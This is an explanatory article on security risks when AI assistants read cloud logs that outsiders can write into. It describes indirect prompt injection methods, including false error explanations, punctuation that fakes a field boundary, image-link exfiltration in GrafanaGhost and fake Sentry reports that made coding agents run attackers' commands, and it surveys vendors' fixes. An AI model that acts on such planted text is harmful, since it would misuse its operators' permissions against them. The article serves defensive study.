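# Security risks of AI assistants that read cloud logs and can act on cloud resources

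## How log text reaches an AI assistant in a cloud account

A log-reading assistant is software that uses a large language model to read a computer system's logs, which are records of its operation. Companies that rent cloud infrastructure use these assistants to summarise error messages, trace the causes of outages and, with some products, make repairs. The industry calls the wider practice AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. Log-reading assistants create a security problem because a public website logs some of what its visitors send. A stranger can therefore get text into the input of an assistant that has permissions on the company's servers, databases and networks.

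The three largest cloud providers all offer such assistants. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced on 31 March 2026 that AWS DevOps Agent was generally available (AWS, 2026). Microsoft offers Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running), and Google has added its Gemini assistant to Google Cloud's log viewer.

### What the records contain

Engineers call the records telemetry and sort them into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a text record of events, such as a failed login, a restart or a request for a page that does not exist. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use or requests per second. A trace follows one request through the services that handle it and shows where it slowed down or failed. Observability tools collect and store this data, let people and programs query it, and raise an alert when a measurement crosses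 a limit, such as too many "not found" errors from a site within a few minutes.

Logs are easier for an outsider to write in than metrics or traces, because they hold free text. A visitor can raise a request count, for example, but cannot write a sentence into it. However, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, an academic study of attacks on such assistants, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues also treat traces and metrics as possible carriers of an attack.

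Error logs are especially likely to contain a visitor's words because people investigating errors need to see the input. An engineer who sees four hundred "no such product" errors needs to know which product numbers the requests contained, and an analyst of failed logins needs the attempted usernames. Pasquini and colleagues point out that well-designed applications therefore keep the input that contributed to an error. An outsider can thus add text to the log by causing an error. Checking the input does not prevent this, because an application that correctly rejects a malformed product number may well log the rejected value as part of recording the rejection.

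The fields that an outsider can typically write are these:

- the requested web address, including the path and any parameters after it;
- request headers, above all the User-Agent (the name a browser gives for itself) and the Referer (the page the visitor supposedly came from), and cookies;
- the names and values of form fields, such as a product number or a search term;
- identifiers in failed operations, such as an attempted username or a non-existent account that someone tried to follow;
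- the text of tickets or chat messages, where the operator lets outsiders submit them.

People with some access to the cloud account can write more of the data the assistant reads. AWS lists resource tags (labels staff attach to servers and databases) among the data its agent consumes, and warns that authorised users may be able to alter tags or logs. But an outsider doesn't need such access. Pasquini and colleagues assume only that the attacker can reach the public interface, whereas earlier research on poisoned telemetry, by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues, assumed the attacker had already compromised part of the system.

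An attacker does not know which fields an application logs, and so has to guess widely. The researchers built a tool that puts the same text in many fields of many requests and also requests pages that do not exist. Against SocialNet, a test application that imitates a social network, the tool sent 120 requests and left 29 telemetry records containing the planted text. The researchers got that count by examining the application afterwards, which a real attacker could not do. A test on one application cannot establish a general rate, but it shows that the guesses need not be precise.

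### One failed request, from server to model

When a visitor asks an online shop for a page that does not exist, the web server returns a 404 ("not found") code and writes a line to its log. The line below is invented, with harmless placeholders where the visitor's text would go.

```
2026-09-14T08:21:07Z level=error service=shop-web status=404
client=203.0.113.24 method=GET path="/items/SAMPLE-TEXT-A"
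referrer="SAMPLE-TEXT-B" user_agent="SAMPLE-TEXT-C"
message="page not found"
```

| Field | Written by | What the visitor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| time, level, service | System | Choose when to send the request, nothing more |
| status | System | Provoke a 404, but not write in the field |
| client | System, from the network connection | Change networks; the value remains an address |
| method | Visitor | Pick from a short list of permitted words |
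| path | Visitor | Write text, within the limits on web addresses |
| referrer | Visitor | Write free text |
| user_agent | Visitor | Write free text |
| message | System | Nothing in this example |

In practice, records of the kind in the last row often mix the visitor's text with the application's own. When someone tried to follow a non-existent user on SocialNet, for example, the application logged a message with the attempted username in the middle of it, rather than in a separate field.

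A collection program copies the line from the server to a central log store. The placeholders arrive unchanged in a store of perhaps millions of lines and have no effect until something retrieves them.

Retrieval usually begins with an alert, but some assistants start from a ticket or chat message, and others run on a schedule. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an example that begins with an alert. An alarm in Amazon's monitoring service sends a notification, which starts a small program that signs the alarm with a secret key and forwards it to AWS DevOps Agent. The signature lets the agent check that the alarm came from a sender with the key, but not who wrote the log lines the agent then fetches.

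An outsider can also trigger the alert that starts the assistant. A burst of requests for missing pages may be enough to cross the 404 limit, and the same requests can plant the text that the assistant will read. If the assistant runs on a schedule, the attacker can plant the text and wait for the next run.

Once active, the assistant queries the log store. Pasquini and colleagues traced one run on SocialNet in which the agent listed the available metrics, read three of them (network errors, dropped packets and memory use), and then fetched the web server's logs. The planted text reached the agent at that fifth step, through a sensible query that any engineer might have made. The agent did not need to visit a suspicious website or open a stranger's file.

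The query result goes into the model's context window, which is the text the model can use to produce its next output. The window also contains the operator's instructions, the alert, and the results of earlier queries. The log line's quotation marks and field names remain, but only as text.

The model then produces either a prose answer for a person to read or a tool call, such as a log search with a time range. A tool call names a function and its arguments in a fixed format, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context window. An investigation may repeat this loop many times before the assistant reports a cause and proposes a remedy. Depending on the design, the proposal goes to an engineer or directly to another agent that can run commands.

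### Summarisers, investigators and remediation agents

What an attacker can achieve by planting a sentence in a log depends on which tools the model can call. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on systems that give models such tools and ranks the systems by autonomy. It describes each level by the tools that only read (such as log queries), the tools that can write, and the gates that the system may not bypass (such as policy checks and human approvals). There are several intermediate levels, including systems that may draft a change but not apply it. Three broader groups, summarisers, investigators and remediation agents, are enough for discussing the risk from planted log text.

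A summariser only returns text and has effectively no tools. For example, Google's log viewer has an "Explain this log entry" button that passes the entry to Gemini Cloud Assist, a product in which security researchers have already found an injection flaw. According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, the viewer sends the text of that single entry with a request to summarise it, and the answer draws on no other entries or resources. Planted text can therefore distort the summary, but it can do further harm only through someone who believes the summary.

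An investigator can also run queries on cloud resources but cannot change them. AWS DevOps Agent is an investigator in its standard form. AWS states that the agent's tools cannot alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases. In the firewall example that Help Net Security describes, the agent reads firewall logs, records of network traffic, routing tables, firewall policies and recent account activity, then presents a plan for a person to review. An investigator gives the model access to far more private information than a summariser does, and it chooses what to look at next.

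A remediation agent can change resources or run commands. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent can run almost any command in the command-line interface for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, except for a few blocked categories such as deletions. The documentation's examples of write commands include restarting a web application, resizing a virtual machine and creating a role assignment, which grants permissions to an identity.

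These labels apply more reliably to configurations than to products. Azure SRE Agent starts with read access, and Microsoft says it cannot take actions until the operator grants it write permissions, which make it a remediation agent. AWS DevOps Agent can also gain the ability to write. The change log in AWS's *What's new* has an entry for 20 May 2026 recording support for read-write connections to GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. A day earlier, AWS raised the limit on external tools from 40 to 500 for each agent space, the unit in which an operator configures the agent. Customers supply these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, and a tool that can write gives the agent an ability that its native tools lack.

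The products are also changing. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), a report on an investor news site, describes a successor called AWS Ops Agent that can "help investigate and resolve issues". That could mean recommending a fix or applying one, depending on the agent's permissions.

Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence is comparatively strong for assistants that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less complete for systems that change configurations.

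### Whose permissions a tool call uses

A language model can access a cloud account only through the program around it. When the model outputs text in the form of a tool call, the program turns it into a request to the cloud provider's API (application programming interface), which software uses to inspect and change resources. The program attaches credentials for a service identity, an account or role meant for software, with a defined set of permissions. The provider checks whether that identity may perform the requested action on that resource, then executes or refuses the request.

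The permission check does not depend on why the model made the call. The API receives the same restart request, under the same identity, whether the model is responding to an engineer's question or to a sentence that a visitor wrote in a User-Agent field. The visitor has no permissions in the account and does not need any, because the request carries the assistant's permissions.

With AWS DevOps Agent, the operator assigns one role for the main account and another for each additional account the agent should reach. A separate role controls what users can see in the agent's web application. AWS recommends giving each role only the permissions its task requires (least privilege), which for an agent that investigates means read-only access.

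Azure SRE Agent can act with its own permissions or with a person's. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has its own managed identity, to which the operator grants Reader or Privileged access over chosen resource groups. If that identity lacks a permission that an action needs, the agent can ask to use a person's permissions instead, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. Only an administrator of the agent, signed in with a work or school account, can approve this, and the agent returns to its own identity when the operation ends. A Reader-level agent whose own role doesn't allow it to restart a server can therefore still do so if an administrator is persuaded to approve the request.

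Even an agent at the Reader level can make some changes. Microsoft assigns every agent a role called Monitoring Contributor, which covers the whole subscription (the billing and management unit that contains the resource groups) and allows the agent to acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings. These permissions are modest compared with the ability to resize machines, but they might be useful to an attacker who wants to hide an alert.

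Permission is also separate from approval, and an action needs both. According to Microsoft, the agent's run mode determines whether it must ask before acting, while its permissions determine whether it can reach the resource at all. The same separation holds when the agent works across providers. Microsoft notes that selecting write access for a Google Cloud connection does not give the agent any additional permissions in Google Cloud.

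### Prompt injection and classic log injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's wishes instead of its operator's. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants the text, called the payload, in data the model reads, such as a web page, a document or a log entry.

AWS defines the attack as embedding malicious instructions in external data, but a log payload need not contain an explicit instruction. It can give a false explanation of the error and suggest a repair that suits the attacker. A model asked to find explanations and repairs may adopt both while appearing to do its job. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish this technique from classical prompt injection, which openly tries to override the task. A broader definition of the attack covers both techniques, since the attacker determines the outcome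 in each.

Log injection is an older term for a different attack. It exploits software that writes untrusted input to a log without encoding it properly, usually to mislead the people and programs that rely on the log. Suppose an application writes one event per line and copies attempted usernames into the log unchanged. A visitor submits a username that contains a line break, followed by text formatted like a record of someone else's successful login. The log then shows a login that never happened. Other variants cut a record short or insert control characters that disrupt the parser, the program that splits each line into fields. Attackers have used these techniques to hide their activity and mislead forensic investigations.

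Strict formatting stops a username that contains a line break from creating a false log record. If the application encodes the line break as visible characters and puts the username between quotation marks that the input cannot close, the whole submission stays in the username field of one record. A parser then correctly finds one failed login with a strange username.

The visitor could instead submit an ordinary sentence as a username, claiming that logins are failing because of an outdated component and recommending a particular replacement. The sentence contains no line break to encode or quotation mark to neutralise. The application stores it in the correct field of a correctly formed record, and a parser handles it without error. The attack depends on what the sentence means to a reader, and encoding keeps that meaning intact because it is designed to preserve a field's contents. Pasquini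 and colleagues therefore conclude that strict log formatting and the usual input cleaning are ineffective against their method. As a defence, they propose deleting or replacing the visitor's text before it reaches the model.

Formatting helps somewhat with that defence. When each value has its own field, a program can identify the path, referrer and browser name as coming from the visitor and treat them differently from the timestamp. This is much harder when applications have mixed visitors' words into their own log messages.

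## Why the design can be manipulated in principle

A log-reading assistant can be manipulated because the model receives the operator's instructions and the visitor's text in one sequence, and the program around the model carries out the model's tool calls with the operator's permissions.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a shop's website builds a command by pasting in a visitor's product number, a visitor who submits a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's value goes into the blank. The database then looks that value up as a product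 number, even if it is valid SQL.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this remedy has no exact counterpart for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and has no separate step that fixes the structure of the command before the data arrives. Training can make a model likely to treat log text as data rather than instructions, but can't enforce this as a database does. The post concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

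Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the problem through the model's internal steps. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the operator or a stranger wrote the token. Later layers combine information from across the sequence as a weighted sum that includes both trusted and untrusted text. Giving the log no weight would protect the model from text planted there, but would also prevent it from reading the log.

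Developers can put the log text between markers and tell the model that everything inside is data. An outsider may be able to forge the closing marker, since it is also text. A program can strip out forgeries, but even genuine markers only label the text and do not restrict what it can influence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

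Unlike a database, which can look up a product number without understanding it, an assistant is useful only if the log can change its conclusions. Separating instructions from data would therefore not be enough to prevent manipulation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can affect an agent's actions, for example through the arguments of a tool call, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. An attacker could do this by planting a false explanation of an error, which contains no command for the model to ignore. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also notes that data can bias a model that has to reason with it.

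Pandey and Bhujang (2026) observe in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that delivery through logs also requires no extra effort from the attacker, because logging systems record incoming traffic by design. In security monitoring, one request can contain both an attempted intrusion and a sentence that gives an innocent explanation for it.

### The assistant as a confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the second feature, borrowed authority, in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX called STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that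 directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records. The user could not have opened the file with their own permissions.

| Hardy's case | Log-reading assistant |
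|---|---|
| A user chooses the output file | An outsider writes in a log field |
| The name BILL | The payload |
| The compiler | The model and the program that runs its tool calls |
| Permission to write in SYSX | The permissions of the service identity |
| The operating system's check | The cloud provider's permission check |
| Writing statistics to STAT | The query or repair the operator wants |
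| The loss of BILL | An unwanted change or disclosure |

Hardy considers several fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to write to such files. It also could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access there. A list of sensitive names would need an update whenever someone added a file. Cloud operators would have the same difficulty if they tried to list every dangerous combination of tool and resource, since restarting a production server is sometimes the correct response.

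Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own capability only for STAT. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to hand over.

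An assistant is harder to repair than the compiler. The compiler's code always distinguished debugging output from statistics, and lacked only a way to indicate to the operating system which authority applied to each. A model has no equally dependable record of whether a proposed restart came from the engineer's request or from a visitor's sentence, so giving it a way to specify whose authority it is using would not help much. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage by planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to any tool the model's output controls.

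OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) argues that a valid credential may give access to a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised, so security teams must also verify whom the agent is acting for.

David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Web logs contain text written by anonymous visitors, who have no privileges in the cloud account. An assistant following the rule would lose its access as soon as it read a field written by a visitor, and could not run the next query in an investigation. The rule is sound, but few operators could apply it to an assistant that reads logs and runs tools in the same session.

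*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relates that definition to information-flow integrity. In its usual strict form, integrity means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted operations. An assistant that chooses repairs by reading logs that contain visitors' text cannot fully meet that requirement.

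### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Less demanding tests check for combinations of abilities that are dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent collect private data and send it out. Willison counts any outbound web request as external communication, including a request to load an image, as well as any link the agent gives a user to click.

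Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but changes its third element. The three properties are:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three in one session. If it needs all three and cannot start again with an empty context window, it should not operate autonomously, and Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

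The table shows how both tests apply to assistants that read logs containing text written by visitors, assuming that the logs, or the resources the assistant can query, contain private data.

| Assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser, plain text only | Incomplete | A and B; passes |
| Summariser whose answers can load images or contain links | Complete | A, B and C; needs supervision |
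| Investigator with no outbound channel | Incomplete | A and B; passes |
| Investigator that can also open internal tickets | Incomplete if no outsider can read them | A, B and C on a literal reading |
| Remediation agent with no outbound channel | Incomplete | A, B and C; needs supervision |
| Remediation agent with an outbound channel | Complete | A, B and C; needs supervision |

A summariser's risk rating depends on what it reads and how its answer appears on the screen. A single log entry created by the attacker's own request may contain little worth stealing. A summariser that reads a thousand entries at once may have other customers' details in its context window, and a link in its answer could then send them to the attacker.

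The tests give different results for a remediation agent that has no outbound channel. The lethal trifecta is incomplete because the agent cannot send private data to the attacker, but the agent might still shut down a database or install a component the attacker recommends. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's addition of state changes. The difference may also disappear in practice, since an agent with broad write permissions could create an outbound channel, for instance by making a private storage area public.

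A less obvious difference between Meta's properties and the trifecta concerns minor write permissions. The standard version of AWS DevOps Agent can open tickets, and a Reader-level Azure SRE Agent can close alerts. Both actions change state, so, read literally, both agents have all three of Meta's properties, but neither action alone completes the trifecta. Requiring approval for every internal ticket seems excessive. Closing an alert is more serious because it could hide an intrusion.

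Willison also objected to Meta's original Rule of Two diagram, which labelled agents with properties A and C but not B "safe". He argued that untrusted input plus the ability to change state could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only on systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, a remediation agent with no access to customer data still has property B if it can restart production servers. It would lack B only in a test environment or a similarly isolated setting.

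Property A, processing untrusted input, is hard to remove from an assistant whose job is to read logs. Meta's example of an internal coding agent suggests filtering data by author before it reaches the agent. A log assistant could drop the fields that visitors write, but engineers may need those fields as evidence. A remediation agent that runs unattended at night is a background process, and Meta concedes that the rule fits such processes poorly when human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

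An assistant that satisfies the Rule of Two can still give unreliable answers. Meta excludes misinformation in the agent's response from the rule because it considers this a less serious consequence. For an assistant that summarises logs, misinformation is the main danger, because an engineer may close a real incident after reading a false summary.

### The attack as a chain of four events

Both tests sort designs into categories and say nothing about how likely an attack is to succeed. For that, it helps to divide the attack into four events. The application logs the payload, the assistant reads it, the model follows it, and the permissions allow the resulting harm. "Follows" here includes accepting a false explanation as well as obeying a command. If each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened, the chance of harm from one attempt is their product:

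P(harm) = P(logged) × P(read) × P(followed) × P(permitted)

The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Event | Invented probability | Defences that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 0.80 | Recording fewer visitor-written fields |
| Read, once logged | 0.25 | Sanitisation; detectors that block suspicious records |
| Followed, once read | 0.10 | Training; markers and warnings around log text |
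| Permitted, once followed | 0.50 | Least privilege; limits on outbound traffic; approval gates |

The product is 0.01, or 1%. For a summariser, the last event is that a person believes the answer and acts on it.

An attacker can easily repeat requests to a public website, so a 1% chance of success per attempt can become a large chance overall. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance is about 87% over 200 attempts. Suppose better training cuts the chance that the model follows the payload from 10% to 1%, so that p falls to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success then falls to about 18% over 200 attempts, but returns to about 86% over 2,000.

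If the service identity cannot perform the harmful action and the assistant has no other way to perform it, the chance of success is zero however many attempts are made. David C recommends emphasizing deterministic safeguards outside the model, like this one, to constrain the system's actions. Bilal and colleagues describe established network operations tools that check whether a proposed change would break connectivity or violate a policy. Such a tool can reject a bad change without determining why the model proposed it, but it can catch only the kinds of harm its rules describe. Approval by a human reviewer is less reliable because a tired engineer may approve a plausible request.

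The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. This is often untrue for attempts on a single operator. Suppose the 0.50 in the table means that half of all operators give their assistants the permission the payload needs. An attacker who sends 200 attempts to one operator meets the same configuration each time. If the permission exists, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. If it does not exist, all 200 fail. The overall chance is therefore about 49%, not 87%. The assumption fits much better when the attacker sends one attempt to each of 200 unrelated operators, and the 87% is then the chance that at least one of them is harmed.

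Counting requests also overstates the number of attempts when the assistant retrieves the entries from many requests together. In the SocialNet test by Pasquini and colleagues, all 29 planted records could reach the model in a single investigation, which is closer to one attempt than to 29.

Attackers and operators can both learn from repeated attempts. An attacker who sees some result can improve the next payload, which raises p. Someone who plants text in a stranger's logs usually sees no reply, but can practice on the same product in their own account. For operators, David C suggests monitoring for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the early failures may leave traces. Rate limits and quick investigation reduce n.

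### Whether better models would remove the problem

One could object that training may teach models to tell instructions from information well enough for practical use, even without a formal boundary between them. People also receive both through the same language, and a competent engineer doesn't obey a sentence found in a log. Pant and colleagues provide some evidence for this view, although they argue for the opposite conclusion. They tried five injection techniques on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, with a system prompt for a financial service. Both models refused the harmful request every time, but the planted text changed the wording and length of some answers.

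The theoretical case against perfect separation starts from a standard result in statistics. Suppose an ideal observer must decide from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and the two are equally common. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the representations of trusted and untrusted text have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. Any overlap therefore makes some errors unavoidable, but they may be rare. For example, a hypothetical TV of 0.98 would give an error rate of 1%.

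Instructions and ordinary text share a vocabulary, so they clearly overlap at the level of single words. It is an assumption that they still overlap once the model has combined each word with its context. Pant and colleagues support this assumption by measuring the distance between the two kinds of text inside Llama 3.1. They report that the distance grows in the early layers and then shrinks, and that the two kinds never separate completely. However, they measure maximum mean discrepancy rather than total variation distance. Maximum mean discrepancy can be low even when two distributions do not overlap at all, so the measurement does not confirm the assumption.

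Training covers finitely many wordings, while an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many others, so good behaviour on the tested wordings cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that a successful attack exists for every model. The argument also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation between instructions and data, such as a policy engine outside the model that decides which tool calls may run.

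The lack of a guarantee matters more when an attacker searches for exceptions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that attackers can use automated optimisation to find inputs that defeat a probabilistic separation. Willison summarises a 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which such persistent attacks got past all twelve published defences it examined, with success rates above 90% against most. The most successful automated attackers could see the defended system's output, which someone writing into a company's logs usually cannot.

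Better separation would not prevent the false explanation from working. Pant and colleagues define a security property that forbids a model's decisions from depending on how untrusted text is encoded, but allows them to depend on what the text means. A model could fully satisfy that property and still believe a well-written lie about an outdated component. More capable models may help by checking the claim against deployment records or other evidence the visitor cannot write, but how often they do so would have to be measured by experiment.

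David C expects that if developers ignore the problem, there will be a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, but that forecast is based on a historical analogy. Reasoning about the design cannot establish the real values of the four probabilities, how hard it is for an attacker to find an assistant with useful permissions, or whether anyone has harmed a company this way.

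## Disclosed flaws and reports from deployed systems

Security researchers have used planted log text to influence AI assistants in several real products. The best-documented case is a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, which responds when a Google Cloud user presses "Explain this log entry". There is much less public evidence that criminals use the method.

### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

Researchers at the security company Tenable set up a mock victim, a small program that Google Cloud runs whenever a web request arrives. They sent it a request with a payload in the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser, and Google Cloud logged the header as usual. They then played the victim's engineer, opening the log viewer and asking Cloud Assist about the entry. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Cloud Assist's summary repeated the attacker's message and included a phishing link to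 a page designed to steal passwords. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes the destination as a "Google phishing page".

The payload began with punctuation that imitated the end of the User-Agent field and of the record around it. The researchers wanted the model to treat the rest as text outside the log entry. Tenable does not report testing the payload without this punctuation, so it is unclear whether the punctuation was necessary.

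The log viewer made the payload hard to notice. It put the log entry in a prompt to Gemini but showed the user only a shortened version of that prompt unless they clicked "Additional prompt details". A user who didn't click it would see a link in an answer from Google's assistant, with no sign that a visitor had supplied it.

The engineer might not have to select the poisoned entry. According to Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-10, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, any question that makes Gemini look for logs could trigger the flaw, such as one about the latest run of a cloud function. An attacker can't choose which entry an engineer selects, but can reasonably expect someone to ask about failing requests eventually.

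Tenable demonstrated the misleading link, but only described the more serious outcomes as possible. Cloud Assist can query Google's inventory of a customer's resources, its monitoring data and its recommendations. An attacker could therefore use a payload to instruct the assistant to list publicly accessible resources or badly set permissions and put the results in a link to the attacker's server. Tenable writes that this "should be possible" because Gemini has permission to query the inventory, but the model might still not carry out such a request.

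The Cloud Assist test ended with the phishing link. The researchers captured private data on a server they controlled, but that data came from the Gemini Browsing Tool, a separate feature that fetches web pages. The blog post's full title is easy to misread on this point because it says that three Gemini vulnerabilities "allowed private data exfiltration".

Tenable lists ten Google Cloud services, including load balancers and storage, through which an attacker with no account could plant the text. It also notes that the attacker could "spray" the text across many customers at once.

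Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025, awarded a bounty on 6 February and said on 5 March that it had fixed the problem. The advisory, published on 19 March, rated the risk "Medium". Liv Matan, whom the advisory credits with the discovery, presented it in a cloud security conference talk, *Read Between The Logs* (2025). Tenable published the blog post on 30 September 2025. The "Medium" rating seems fair for what Tenable demonstrated, since an engineer would have to ask for a summary, click the link and enter a password on the wrong page.

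Google's fix stops log summaries from displaying clickable links. Summaries used to show a few linked words, but now they print the web address in plain text beside those words, so engineers can see where it leads and can't follow a disguised link by accident. The fix also makes the inventory scenario harder to carry out, because someone would have to copy a long address full of company data into a browser. It doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

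However, the fix takes effect only after the model has followed the payload. The application still logs the visitor's text, and Cloud Assist still reads it. Even without a link, a payload could make the summary describe an intrusion as a harmless fault or advise the engineer to loosen a permission. It could also make the summary show a web address as text and ask the engineer to visit it. Removing links does not limit what Cloud Assist can look up, although an attacker would need another way to get stolen data out. The vendor mentions no change to the shortened prompt in the response that Tenable published.

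### Similar flaws in other products

In September 2025, Tom Neaves described a closely related problem on LevelBlue's *SpiderLabs Blog*. It affects the AI assistants now included in some of the tools that security teams use to collect and search logs. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, he reported that planted log text could make these assistants change the details of an attack, hide it altogether or invent events as a distraction. An assistant that only summarises logs and has no tools could do all of this. Neaves withheld one of his three scenarios, in which an assistant summarises Windows event logs, while he worked with the vendor. In January 2026, LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* named the vendor as Microsoft.

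A flaw in Grafana, a widely used tool for viewing telemetry, let an attacker steal private data through an image instead of a phishing link. Noma Security disclosed it in April 2026 under the name GrafanaGhost. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attacker puts instructions in a web address that Grafana logs. The instructions tell Grafana's assistant to include an image from the attacker's server in its answer, with private data in the request for the image. The browser sends the data when it tries to load the image. Grafana had a check meant to block outside images, but Noma found a way to write the address so that the check accepted it as safe while the browser treated it as external. The model also refused the instructions until the researchers found a keyword that made it comply.

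Grafana disputes how dangerous the attack was. Its security chief, Joe McManus, told CyberScoop that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it warned that they were malicious. Noma replied, according to a summary on daily.dev, that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran silently. If Grafana is right, the risk is much smaller than Noma describes. The public statements don't settle the matter, but SecurityWeek reports that the attack starts when a user interacts with a log entry, so it requires at least some user action.

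Researchers at Eye Security tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that often has access to its owner's files, email and cloud accounts, and largely failed. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the program logged two request headers without filtering them when a connection closed early. A stranger could place almost 14,800 characters in the log this way. OpenClaw also read its own logs when its owner asked for help with a fault, so the stranger's text could reach the model. But when the researchers asked their test agent to debug itself, it found the payload, warned them of a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. They could not reliably change this outcome. They still reported the flaw, reasoning that a determined attacker with that much space might write something more convincing.

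One attack on coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, uses false error reports. Many websites use Sentry, a service that collects error reports, and include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send them. Anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. An outsider can control most of the record this way, whereas a web request usually lets them control only a few fields.

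Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes false reports containing a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. Developers' machines often hold keys to cloud accounts, so the attack could also damage resources in those accounts. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the technique worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Instructions to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it.

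Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company tested the attack on more than 100 organisations and had an 85% success rate "against injected errors". That figure is hard to interpret because The Hacker News does not say whether it is a share of reports, agents or organisations, and Tenet Security writes that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors. If the 85% leaves out reports that no agent opened, the chance that a given false report does harm would be lower than 85%.

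The vendors responded to these findings in quite different ways.

| Product | Vendor's response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Stopped showing clickable links in log summaries | Tenable |
| Microsoft's log summariser | Judged the problem below its threshold for immediate servicing | LevelBlue |
| Grafana | Patched the component that displays images | daily.dev |
| OpenClaw | Patched the flaw before Eye Security published it | Eye Security |
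| Sentry | Declined a fix at the root and blocked one specific payload string | The Next Web |

Google and Grafana both changed how their products display the model's answer. This is practical because a vendor can control which links and images appear on a page much more easily than it can keep a model from being misled. Sentry's filter is the weakest of the changes, since an attacker can reword a false report. But Sentry also has the fewest options, because its service is designed to accept error reports from strangers' browsers and other companies build the agents that read them. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible", which may be true of its own part of the system, but the developer's agent could still ask for approval before it runs a command.

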